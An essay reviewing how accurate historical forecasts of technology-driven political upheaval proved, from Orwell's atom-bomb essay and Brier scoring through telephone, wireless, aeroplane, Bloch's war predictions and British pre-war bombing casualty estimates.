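# How accurate past predictions of technology-driven political upheaval turned out to be

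## What these predictions claim and how they are scored

For about 150 years, people have forecast that some new technology would upset the political order. Inventors, novelists, generals, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have expected machines to end war, bring down governments, make borders meaningless or put most people out of work. Many of these forecasts were for dates that have now passed, so we can compare them with what happened. People are making similar forecasts about artificial intelligence, and the record of the older ones is some guide to how much weight the new ones deserve.

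The old forecasts are hard to score because few forecasters gave a date or a probability, and many packed several claims into one sentence. A short essay from 1945 has most of these problems.

### An example: Orwell on the atomic bomb

About ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, a piece for the London weekly *Tribune*, predicted how the new weapon would affect world politics. Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets and rifles had made revolutions possible, while tanks and bombers strengthened the state. Orwell gathered from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of making the bomb, and concluded that it would push power into still fewer hands. He expected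 two or three super-states to own it, tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and rule the world between them. The bomb would probably end large-scale wars while "prolonging indefinitely a 'peace that is no peace'".

The essay has a reputation as an accurate prediction. The Los Angeles Times, in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), ranked it fourth and credited Orwell with foreseeing the Cold War, though it noted that he did not address what would happen if one of the super-states collapsed.

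Whether Orwell was right depends on which sentence one checks and in which year. There are three types of claim in his essay and in most predictions of this kind. A capability claim is about what a technology will be able to do. An adoption claim is about how widely and how soon people will use it. A political-effect claim is about how it will change who holds power, how states behave or whether they survive. Each claim has its own timing or no stated timing.

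| Part of Orwell's prediction | Type | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb can kill millions in seconds and takes a huge industrial effort to make | Capability | Present tense, 1945 | Right |
| The Soviet Union will get it | Adoption | "Within a few years" | Right: first Soviet test in August 1949 |
| Only three or four countries can make it | Adoption | Present tense, 1945 | Five had tested one by 1964; nine had one by 2006 |
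| The states that own it will not fight large-scale wars | Political effect | "Indefinitely" | No war on the scale of 1939–45 so far |
| Subject peoples and oppressed classes will lose the power to revolt | Political effect | None | Mostly wrong: dozens of colonies became independent within thirty years, and mass protest helped end communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 |
| Two or three super-states will share out the world in a "horribly stable" order | Political effect | None | Roughly right until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |

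The claim about the Soviet bomb is easy to score because it is the only one with a usable date. The prediction in the last row has no date, so a reader in 1985 would have called it a striking success and a reader in 1992 would have called it a failure, even though both had read Orwell correctly.

Political-effect claims are also the most likely of the three to be wrong, because they usually depend on the other two. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a technology will work, 80% sure that people will adopt it if it works, and 80% sure that the predicted upheaval will follow if they do. The probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Even when the upheaval happens on time, the forecaster may have been wrong about the cause. The great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since 1945, as Orwell expected, but showing that the bomb is the reason requires a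 separate argument.

### Ways of making a forecast

Orwell forecast by applying one big theory to everything. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring political experts' predictions, calls people who do this hedgehogs, and those who combine many smaller considerations foxes.

The other main methods are more formal. The US National Academies, in *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, sort them into expert judgement, trend extrapolation, models and scenarios. Trend extrapolation continues a measured trend, as Moore's law does for computer chips, and it goes wrong when the forces behind the trend change. Expert panels pool opinions. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed so that loud or senior people would not sway the rest. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers,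 and revise their own over several rounds. Statistical models use past data to estimate how often an outcome follows certain conditions. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, usually without a probability, which makes it the hardest kind of prediction to mark right or wrong. Exact scoring requires a stated probability, which can come from any of these methods or from a person's own judgement.

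The National Academies argue that accuracy is not the only test of a forecast. In their view, a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This is a fair point, especially about warnings, since people who heed a warning may prevent what it predicts. But nobody can observe the decisions people would have made otherwise, so a forecaster can nearly always claim this kind of success afterwards, whereas outsiders can check accuracy.

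### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ is the outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

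The measure comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squared gaps for that reason, and a little algebra shows why they work. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks the chance of rain is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The part q(1 − q) is out of the forecaster's hands. The part (p − q)² vanishes only when p equals q, so honesty gives the best expected score. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original scale ran from 0 to 2, double the one now common.)

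An invented example shows how the score behaves. Take twenty countries, and ask of each whether a coup or revolution will topple its government within ten years. In two of them it does. The base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen among comparable cases, is therefore 10%. Four people forecast:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Says "never" | 0% for all twenty | 0.10 |
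| Uses the base rate | 10% for all twenty | 0.09 |
| Alarmist | 90% for five countries, including both that fall; 0% for the rest | 0.12 |
| Careful | 40% for the same five; 0% for the rest | 0.06 |

The alarmist's score is (2 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 20, or about 0.12. The alarmist named both of the governments that fell but still scored worse than someone who ruled out every upheaval. The careful forecaster had the same shortlist of five and got half the alarmist's score just by being less sure about it.

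The alarmist and the careful forecaster differ in calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events that the alarmist put at 90% happened only 40% of the time, while the careful forecaster gave events that happened equally often the correct probability of 40%. Real forecasters often resemble the alarmist. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, rain fell only half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more. Calibration is not enough by itself, because the base-rate forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one country from another.

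Two upheavals are also very few to judge a forecaster by. If upheaval had occurred in four of the five shortlisted countries, the alarmist would have scored better than the careful forecaster, with 0.04 against 0.08.

The person who says "never" is applying the no-change baseline, the rule of predicting that everything will stay as it is. This crude rule is hard to beat when events are rare. The classic case is from 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular regions. According to Stephenson (2000), *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Finley reported that 96.6% of them were correct. A critic named Gilbert replied that year that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

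Finley's forecasts did have skill, but the percentage correct didn't reflect it. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, while Stephenson calculates that 100 random warnings would have been right about twice. Finley also caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, whereas always predicting "no tornado" would have caught none.

Political violence is also uncommon. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, report that 87% of their country-months (one country in one month) had no deaths from armed conflict. In an earlier competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries, including some elaborate machine-learning systems, scored worse than a model that always predicted no change. The entries did worst at predicting new conflicts in places that had been peaceful.

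A different measure can reverse the verdict, as it did for Finley. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tests HydraNet, a neural network that forecasts violence in small map squares up to 36 months ahead. For violence involving a state, HydraNet got a Brier score of 0.009, slightly worse than the no-change rule's 0.007. HydraNet did better on average precision, which measures how well the squares a model ranks as most dangerous match the ones where violence occurs. It scored 0.304, compared with 0.13 for the no-change rule and about 0.005 for guessing. Its average precision fell from about 0.6 at the start of the three years to below 0.25 by the end. Predictions of technological upheaval often look several decades ahead.

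The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading for sceptics as well as for alarmists. A commentator who dismissed every predicted revolution of the past century would have a high percentage correct but would have missed every revolution that happened.

### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

Most historical predictions never reach the stage where a Brier score is possible. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, set out to learn how accurate forecasts with horizons of ten years or more tend to be. Luke Muehlhauser worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts in its own decisions. He looked for retrospective evaluations, studies that collect old forecasts and score them against what happened, and found only a few, with serious flaws. He lists seven obstacles:

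1. Vague wording. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988. They did not give the accuracy that would count as reliable.
2. Outcomes that nobody can check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. That is precise, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.
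3. No stated confidence. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. Among themselves they had put the probability at about 30%, as the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman recounts. Kennedy took the phrase to mean good odds.
4. No baseline. A forecaster can pile up correct answers by choosing easy questions, and Muehlhauser's illustration is "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion." Tetlock's political questions came with fixed answer options, so a random guesser's success rate was known in advance, at one half or one third. Long-range exercises rarely allow such a comparison.
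5. Weak incentives. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them, so their authors had little reason to fear being wrong.
6. Weak causal design. Even where some forecasters clearly beat others, the reason is seldom clear without a randomised trial. One chart in the article shows superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, doing far better than ordinary participants about a year ahead. The chart alone cannot separate talent from practice or training.
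7. Doubtful relevance. Tetlock's experts answered carefully drafted questions, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over five years. Open Philanthropy's staff write their forecasts quickly, often imprecisely, and sometimes about things that have never happened before.

Predictions of technological upheaval have nearly all of these problems. The seventh is especially difficult for them because the central claim of many such predictions is that nothing comparable has happened yet.

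Muehlhauser also describes an eighth problem that he leaves off his list, which is that scorers can make odd judgements. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new evaluation of more than 400 long-range forecasts, and the scorers treated every one as a claim that something would first happen around a given year. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The scorers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another, from 1978, put the share of Canadian women in employment at 55.2% in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the scorers counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The wording of an old forecast often leaves unclear whether it means that something will be true in a given year or that it will first become true then.

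Muehlhauser concludes that the existing studies cannot settle whether long-range forecasting works. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper on whether anyone can predict the effects of present actions on the far future, accepts his reading and adds that no data set exists for horizons of more than a century. Better evidence on shorter horizons has since come from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored experts' forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years.

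One objection is that Muehlhauser's question is too broad to have an answer. In the online discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a former prediction-market trader pointed out that some things about the next decade are nearly certain (the sun will exist) and others are impossible to predict (how a particular coin will land), so measured accuracy depends heavily on who picked the questions. This seems right, and it is a reason to score claims about capability, adoption and political effects separately, since a single average would mostly reflect how many of each kind were included.

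### Famous hits and famous misses

A cruder form of question selection occurs in ordinary argument. Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few old forecasts that now look prescient, and people who think it doesn't tend to list a few embarrassing ones. Orwell listed failed forecasts in the 1945 essay, citing the old hopes that the aeroplane would abolish frontiers and that radio would bring nations together. He now appears on other people's lists of prescient forecasters. Either kind of list can be accurate without showing how often such forecasts come true, because nobody has counted the ones left out.

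Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose that one country out of twenty has a revolution each year, and that a hundred commentators each name, with total confidence and no real insight, the country where it will happen. About five of them will be right and will become well known for it. Cautious forecasters will not be among them, because they made no bold calls. The next year, each of the five again has a one-in-twenty chance of being right. Over many years, their Brier scores will average about 0.095, nearly twice as bad as the 0.05 of someone who predicts every year that no country will have a revolution.

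Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the real forecasts were three years of experts' quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts known for a big win against the consensus were the worst forecasters in the group over the long term. Forecasting quarterly inflation is very different from forecasting the fall of governments, and a political forecaster may make only one bold prediction in a lifetime, which leaves no long-term record to average. But the selection effect doesn't depend on the subject, so it is a reason to check what else a celebrated forecaster predicted.

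Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing a set of documents before looking at the outcomes, then scoring every forecast in them, including the dull ones. They have done this for some technical forecasts from the 1960s onwards. For earlier predictions, historians often have only the remarks that someone later quoted, usually because they had turned out very right or very wrong.

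## Telephone, wireless and aeroplane: predictions made from 1876 to 1940

Two researchers have tried to look beyond quoted remarks to larger sets of predictions made before 1940. The historian George Wise studied more than 1,500 predictions that Americans published between 1890 and 1940. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied 186 predictions about the telephone. Many political hopes of the time were based on the idea that machines that brought people closer together would also bring peace.

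### Peace through contact

The hope that better communication would bring peace is older than the telephone. On 16 August 1858 operators sent the first official message through a telegraph cable under the Atlantic, announcing that England and America were "united by telegraph" and wishing for peace on earth, according to *The Father of the Atlantic Cable*, an account of the cable's promoter Cyrus Field. Ten days earlier *The Times* of London had written that nothing since Columbus had so enlarged human activity, a line that Cyrus's brother Henry Field put at the front of *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. The hope assumed that nations fight largely because they misunderstand each other. Some people doubted it even then. One American minister warned in a sermon about the cable that people too easily take good results for granted once they have the means to achieve them.

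The 1858 transatlantic cable failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866. Britain and the United States have not fought each other since, so for those two countries the wish for peace came true. But they had been at peace since 1815, and the no-change baseline would have given the same forecast. Their worst later crisis came in 1861, when an American warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer. No cable was working at the time, and some historians think the slow post helped by giving both governments time to calm down.

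Faster messages did not keep other countries at peace. The German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were cousins, exchanged friendly telegrams in the last days of July 1914, but Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. In 1917 Germany telegraphed a proposal for an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war.

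People expected much the same of the telephone. *Scientific American* forecast in 1881 that it would create a "kinship of humanity", according to the journalist Graham Rayman. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley expected it to weaken local ties in favour of national ones. Pool compiled a longer list of predictions, which Elon University summarises in its archive. People said the telephone would help democracy, give grassroots organisers a new tool, and change politics and the way armies fight. Some of the predictions contradicted each other, with some commentators expecting the telephone to give a repressive government a line into every home and others expecting it to let Americans criticise their government more freely.

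The most famous prediction of this kind is Guglielmo Marconi's claim that the wireless era would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous." Megan Logan, in *Marconi Hoped the Wireless Telegraph Would Make War 'Ridiculous,' Was Adorable*, traces it to a 1912 article in *Technical World Magazine*. Marconi, the pioneer of wireless telegraphy, expected wireless to transform the economy, though people now usually quote his claim as a naive hope about communication. He thought that within two generations wireless would carry heat, light and all the power that industry needed, and would even fertilise the fields. Governments would have to own the sources of power, and then the railways, ships and factories, which would bring about a "semi-socialistic state" and free people from many economic burdens. Marconi didn't spell out why this would end war, but presumably nations with so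 much cheap power would have little left to fight over.

This makes the forecast easier to check than the famous sentence alone. Two generations from 1912 ended around 1970. By then wireless telephony was in use worldwide, but nobody was sending industrial power through the air, so wireless power could not have brought about the predicted economic changes. Several European governments did take over railways and power stations, but for other reasons. The claim about war failed within two years, as Marconi's own career shows. In Sunday Magazine's *Marconi on the War Needs and Ideals of Italy*, a reprint of a 1917 article, Marconi, by then an Italian senator, explains why Italy could not have stayed neutral. In *Device to Supplant News Tickers*, Marconi (1920) told readers that they had no idea how far wireless had advanced since 1914 because "all new inventions have been commandeered".

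Radio broadcasting spread in the 1920s and raised the hope that citizens would hear their leaders directly and judge them better. On 12 March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt gave American listeners his first "fireside chat". The next day Joseph Goebbels became propaganda minister in Germany, where he soon controlled the radio stations. Radio served both an elected president and a dictatorship, so neither the hopeful forecast nor a pessimistic one fits both countries.

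### Peace through the air

The hope that the aeroplane would abolish frontiers, which Orwell cited as a failed forecast, was in print long before aeroplanes existed. In an open letter of 1864, the novelist Victor Hugo predicted that flying machines would abolish frontiers immediately and for ever, and armies too. Frontiers remain, and most states now control the air above their territory and check passports at airports.

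Orville Wright wrote in a 1917 letter that he and his brother Wilbur had thought their invention would make further wars "practically impossible". They reasoned that observers in aircraft would see any surprise attack coming, and that no country would start a war against an equal if it could win only by wearing the enemy down. The letter is weaker evidence than a forecast made at the time, because Orville was recalling in wartime what the brothers had believed years before. They were right about what aircraft could do. In September 1914 Allied airmen spotted the German army turning east of Paris, which helped the French and British stop it on the Marne. But governments had gone to war anyway, and the fighting on the Western Front became the war of exhaustion that the Wrights had expected everyone to avoid.

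By the 1930s some people wanted to use aircraft to enforce peace. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932 the French government proposed putting the heaviest bombers under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, but the conference failed. The novelist H. G. Wells (1933) went much further in *The Shape of Things to Come*, a dated history of the next century and more. In it, a "last war cyclone" lasts from 1940 to 1950, starting with a clash between Germans and Poles at Danzig. A plague follows, and finally a world government run by the airmen who control what is left of transport.

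War did break out over Danzig, in September 1939, about four months before Wells's date. Wells is therefore often said to have foreseen the war, and the forecast deserves some credit because it was specific and printed six years in advance. But it concerned a quarrel between two states in the near future, and Danzig was already an obvious trouble spot in 1933. His forecasts of what aircraft would do to the political order all failed. The war ended in 1945 with clear winners, no plague brought down the states of Europe, and pilots do not govern the world.

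### Wise's 1,556 predictions

A dozen examples can't show how often such predictions came true. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, took the predictions that Americans had made about future technology and its effects and compared them with the outcomes. J. Scott Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, gives the total as 1,556 published predictions, on social, technological, economic and political change. Wise's abstract states the results as comparisons, without percentages:

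- Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were in the process of coming true.
- General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it.
- Predictions that things would stay the same were neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change.
- Predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change itself.

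The first result is hard to interpret without a baseline, because being right 40% of the time would be poor for yes-or-no questions but excellent for detailed claims about a world forty years away. The 40% also counts predictions "in the process" of coming true, and a prediction without a deadline can stay in that category indefinitely. The share that had actually come true by 1976 must therefore have been lower, unless no predictions were in that category.

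Wise found no relation between specific expertise and accuracy, but Armstrong writes that people with experience in the relevant field "seemed to do slightly better" than outsiders. Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, was arguing that clients waste their money on experts, so he had no motive to exaggerate their advantage. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. If the 1,556 predictions were split evenly between insiders and outsiders, a gap of less than about five percentage points would not have been statistically significant. A larger gap could also have gone undetected if insiders were a small minority or if a few people made many of the predictions. Either way, a reader in 1920 would have gained little by asking whether a prediction came from an engineer or a journalist.

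The result about predictions of no change seems to conflict with the Finley tornado case and the conflict forecasts, where "nothing will happen" was very hard to beat. The difference probably comes from the choice of questions. The no-change baseline covers every region and every month, including all the quiet ones. People publish a prediction that horses will go on pulling carts because others are saying that they won't. Published predictions of continuity are therefore concentrated on the things most likely to change, and they lack the advantage that the baseline gets from the quiet cases.

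The fourth result bears most directly on political predictions, and smaller pieces of evidence agree with it. Invention & Technology, a magazine on the history of technology, looked back at an article from about a century earlier by the explosives inventor Hudson Maxim on inventions that the world still needed. It judged most of the forecasts, which were about devices, "impressively close to the truth". Timing was harder to predict, even for devices. A modern note to World's Work's *The Advance of "Wireless"* (1905) points out that nearly all the inventors and promoters of the day underestimated how much work radio still needed. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, a survey of the literature, finds that forecasts of technologies have a poor record and forecasts of their implications a worse one. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* found that past futurists judged feasibility better than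 timing or social consequences.

Two reasons probably contributed to the gap. Predictions of effects fail more easily because they also depend on claims about capability and adoption. Effects are also harder to check. It is easy to see whether people fly across the Atlantic but hard to see whether wireless has made nations friendlier, and a judge who finds no clear sign of an effect may mark the prediction as failed. This difficulty can't explain the whole gap, though, because predictions of the effects that are easiest to check, such as the end of war or of frontiers, are among the clearest failures.

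### Pool's study of the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Pool investigated who had foreseen the telephone's social effects, and by what method. *Forecasting the Internet*, in which Constance Book and Frontani later applied Pool's method, describes how it worked. Pool collected 186 predictions made over 65 years and sorted them into four types. Type A predictions are about how people will use the telephone, and type B predictions also include a resulting change in society. Type C predictions go straight from wide use to a change in society, and type D is everything else. Pool then compared the predictions with the telephone's later history.

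A selection shows how mixed they were. The verdicts in the last column are not Pool's.

| Prediction about the telephone | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wires will join homes and shops through central exchanges, and one city to another | Alexander Graham Bell, 1878 | Right |
| People will use it to hear concerts, plays and news at home | Many, including Theodore Puskas, who started such a service in Hungary in 1893 | Worked on a small scale until radio replaced it |
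| It will end letter-writing | Various commentators | Wrong: Americans sent far more mail in 2000 than in 1900 |
| It will help defeat crime | Journalists and reformers | Wrong |
| It will spread people out of the cities | Various commentators | They did move out, but cars may explain more of it |
| It will allow skyscrapers, since offices no longer need to be at street level | Writers on cities, from 1902 | Skyscrapers spread, but they also needed lifts and steel frames |

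Pool found that the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together. To predict how society will change, a forecaster needs to know what engineers can build and roughly what it will cost. The forecaster also needs to know who would pay that price, and so how many people will have the technology and what they will do with it. Bell's 1878 letter to investors had to deal with both the technology and the market, but few of the predictions did, according to Book and Frontani. Those about crime came from neither the telephone companies nor the police, and forecasters who considered the market might have realized that criminals could rent telephones too.

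Understanding the existing market was not enough to predict the telephone's future. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down Bell's patents for $100,000 in late 1876, reportedly calling the telephone an "electrical toy". Western Union sent nearly 20 million messages that year and Orton understood its business very well, but he judged the telephone as it then was. The company went into the telephone business the following year.

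Pool's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Bell's associates built the system that Bell had described, and Theodore Vail, who ran the Bell company's business from 1878 and later headed AT&T, spent decades making sure that it reached nearly everyone. A forecast is more likely to come true when the forecaster is in charge of carrying it out, whatever method produced it. Some people also considered both the technology and the market and were still wrong. Puskas had a working system and more than six thousand paying subscribers, and his idea failed only because of a rival invention. Showing that the method works would require counting how many of the forecasters who used it failed.

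### Who did the judging, and what survived in print

Both studies depend on a researcher deciding, decades later, whether a loosely worded claim came true. Pool admitted that such "aft-casts" are "almost as hard as forecasts". In *America Calling* (1992), a detailed study of how Americans used the telephone, the sociologist Claude Fischer concluded, in Rayman's summary, that nobody could prove that any of the grand effects had occurred. He found that Americans had used the telephone to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously, and that it was closer to the washing machine than to fire. A judge who accepted that view would mark nearly every type B and type C prediction as a failure, including the ones that other historians count as successes.

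The verdict on a prediction also depends on when it is judged. According to a post on ibiblio, an online archive, mobile phones have shown that the telephone was unfinished, which casts some doubt on Pool's claim to have assessed it in retrospect. In 1922 a writer in *The New Republic* joked that radio would one day make everyone instantly accessible, day or night, to all the bores they knew. Wise or Pool would have had to call that prediction wrong, but a judge today would call it one of the best of the period.

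Published predictions may also be unrepresentative of the predictions people made. Pool relied heavily on journalists, historians and other writers, and Book and Frontani point out that newspapers do not publish forecasts by high-school students, even though an experiment found students as good as industry experts at predicting which technologies would succeed. Editors also prefer striking claims to dull ones, which probably lowers the success rate in any collection of published predictions. This effect may be stronger for political predictions, because a forecast that war will end makes a better headline than a forecast of an improved vacuum tube. Part of the gap that Wise found could therefore reflect editors' choices rather than forecasters' accuracy.

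One set of predictions from the period largely avoids selection by hindsight, because the respondents were chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. Another article in American Heritage describes how a newspaper syndicate sent a questionnaire to 74 writers, officials, business leaders, clergymen and other notables before the World's Columbian Exposition opened in Chicago in 1893, asking for short predictions about life in the 1990s. A modern book reprints the answers together. *Today Then* (1995), the American Physical Society's review of that book, concentrates on technology and concludes, "How wrong they were!" That is one reader's impression rather than a count, and the respondents were looking a hundred years ahead, a much longer period than most of the people in Wise's sample could have been judged over.

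## War, bombing and nuclear weapons: predictions made from 1898 to 2009

Most of the people who predicted what the telephone and the aeroplane would do to politics were inventors, journalists and reformers. The best-known predictions about war came partly from people who had studied it for years or whose job was to prepare for it. Some of them gave figures, which makes it possible to find the step where their forecasts went wrong.

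### Bloch: war as suicide

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, spent eight years on a six-volume study, *The Future of War*, published in Russian in 1898. He explained its argument to the British journalist W. T. Stead in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), an English edition of the last volume.

Bloch's argument began with improvements in firearms. Soldiers could fire about twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, bullets carried much further, and with smokeless powder a shot no longer gave away the soldier's position. Bloch estimated that a hundred men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards. He therefore expected all armies to dig in. He predicted that after terrible slaughter in the first battles, they would stop trying to break through, and the war would become "a kind of stalemate" lasting at least two years.

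The rest of Bloch's argument was economic. Keeping ten million men in the field would cost the five main continental powers £4 million a day. Mobilisation would take labourers off the farms and fill the railways with troops. Without imports, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days in 1895. Bloch expected hunger to strike first in the industrial cities, where socialism was strongest, and to end in revolution. He concluded that war between the great powers had become impossible "except at the price of suicide".

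| What Bloch expected | What happened in 1914–18 |
|---|---|
| Soldiers dig in, and neither side can break through | Right on the Western Front from late 1914 to early 1918, less so in the east |
| The war lasts at least two years | Right: it lasted just over four |
| Even the richest powers cannot stand the cost | Wrong: by the end of 1916 Britain alone was spending more than £4 million a day |
| Hunger at home decides the war | Partly right: shortages weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary and helped to set off the Russian revolution |
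| Revolution overthrows governments | Right in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary; wrong in Britain, France and Italy |
| Neither side can win on the battlefield | Wrong: the Allies broke the German front in 1918 |

Bloch was also wrong about which country would suffer most. Sapper (2008), in *Overcoming War*, credits Bloch with predicting revolution in Russia, but Bloch told Stead that Russia could bear a war better than its neighbours because it grew more food than it ate. Russia was the first great power to collapse. It had grain in 1917, but too little of it reached Petrograd, the capital, where protests over bread turned into a revolution. Bloch had mentioned that moving food by rail would be difficult in wartime, in Russia as well as Germany, but he left this out of his comparison.

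Bloch's largest error was to conclude that a great war would not happen because it would be ruinous. He assumed that governments would stop preparing for war once they understood this. Many of them did accept his facts. Russia's war ministry recommended the book to its staff officers, and a reviewer in The Spectator saw no reason to doubt the firepower figures. But a general staff that feared a long war could also conclude that it had to win a short one, and in 1914 Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks.

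Bloch knew this step was weak. When Stead objected that nations do not always consider the consequences of war, Bloch answered that if they did, they would seldom go to war. He conceded in the preface that a war might still break out suddenly. He also told Stead that if anyone started the next war, it would only demonstrate "the impossibility of making war". In that claim, "impossible" meant "ruinous", so no event could have proved him wrong. Bloch's forecast is one of the best descriptions from any period of what a great war would be like, but it did not help predict whether the war would happen.

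### Bombing and panic

Bloch expected civilians to give way before armies did, and after 1918 many people expected air raids to make civilians give way within days. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombing cities would break a nation's will. The politician Stanley Baldwin warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", according to the timeline in *The Blitz Companion*, a history of the bombing of Britain.

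*The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces how British officials turned this fear into numbers. In 1924 the Air Staff calculated from the German raids of 1917–18 that each ton of bombs caused fifty casualties, killed and injured together. The sample was small. In the whole war, 25 raids on the County of London killed 594 people and injured 1,708, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1937). Through the 1930s officials multiplied the figure of fifty by ever larger estimates of the tonnage the German air force could drop. By 1937 most senior civil officials did not know where the figure came from. A year later the department in charge of air-raid precautions raised it to 72, based on a few raids on Barcelona in which 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties.

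In 1937 Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, assumed that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would need too much timber, and the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. *The expected holocaust*, a post on Airminded, a historian's blog, combines the official assumptions of about 1938 that 3,500 tons of bombs would fall on London in the first 24 hours and that each ton would kill 24 people, which implies 84,000 deaths on the first day.

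Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | British estimate before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in raids on large cities |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
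| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | About 222,000 in the whole war |

The planners overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would kill. Their forecast of 1.8 million casualties, at fifty casualties a ton, implied 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany eventually dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, nearly twice as much, and killed a tenth as many people as the planners' figures implied. Many of those bombs fell outside crowded city centres, and the bombing was spread over several years rather than the two months the planners had assumed. But even in raids on large cities, a ton of explosive killed four or five people, compared with about seventeen in the planners' figures.

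Titmuss gives some of the credit to shelters and evacuation but thinks the gap is too wide for a purely technical explanation. Officials had accepted old figures uncritically and done little research on what explosive bombs do. Better evidence was available from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had studied air raids in Spain and offered the government what he had learned. He wrote in *ARP* (1938) that the government had not asked him a single question since his return in January.

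The evidence for the forecast of panic was even weaker. In 1924 the first committee on air-raid precautions concluded that the effect on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. It relied partly on reports that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations on one night in 1918. But going underground during a raid is not panic. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), an article on a British government history blog, describes it as a precaution taken by people in risky areas or flimsy housing. The article quotes a woman in west London who wrote to her brother in 1917 that she had "got past the stage of being nervous".

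Doctors were more alarmed than officials. In 1938 a committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which by the government's figures meant three to four million cases in the first six months of war. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 regular soldiers to control the crowds leaving the city. Neither the wave of mental illness nor the mass flight happened. The event that looked most like the predicted panic was a crush on the stairs of the Bethnal Green shelter in March 1943 that killed 173 people. *The Bethnal Green Shelter Disaster*, a journal article on the evidence, argues that later press claims distorted the causes, which were far more complicated than panic.

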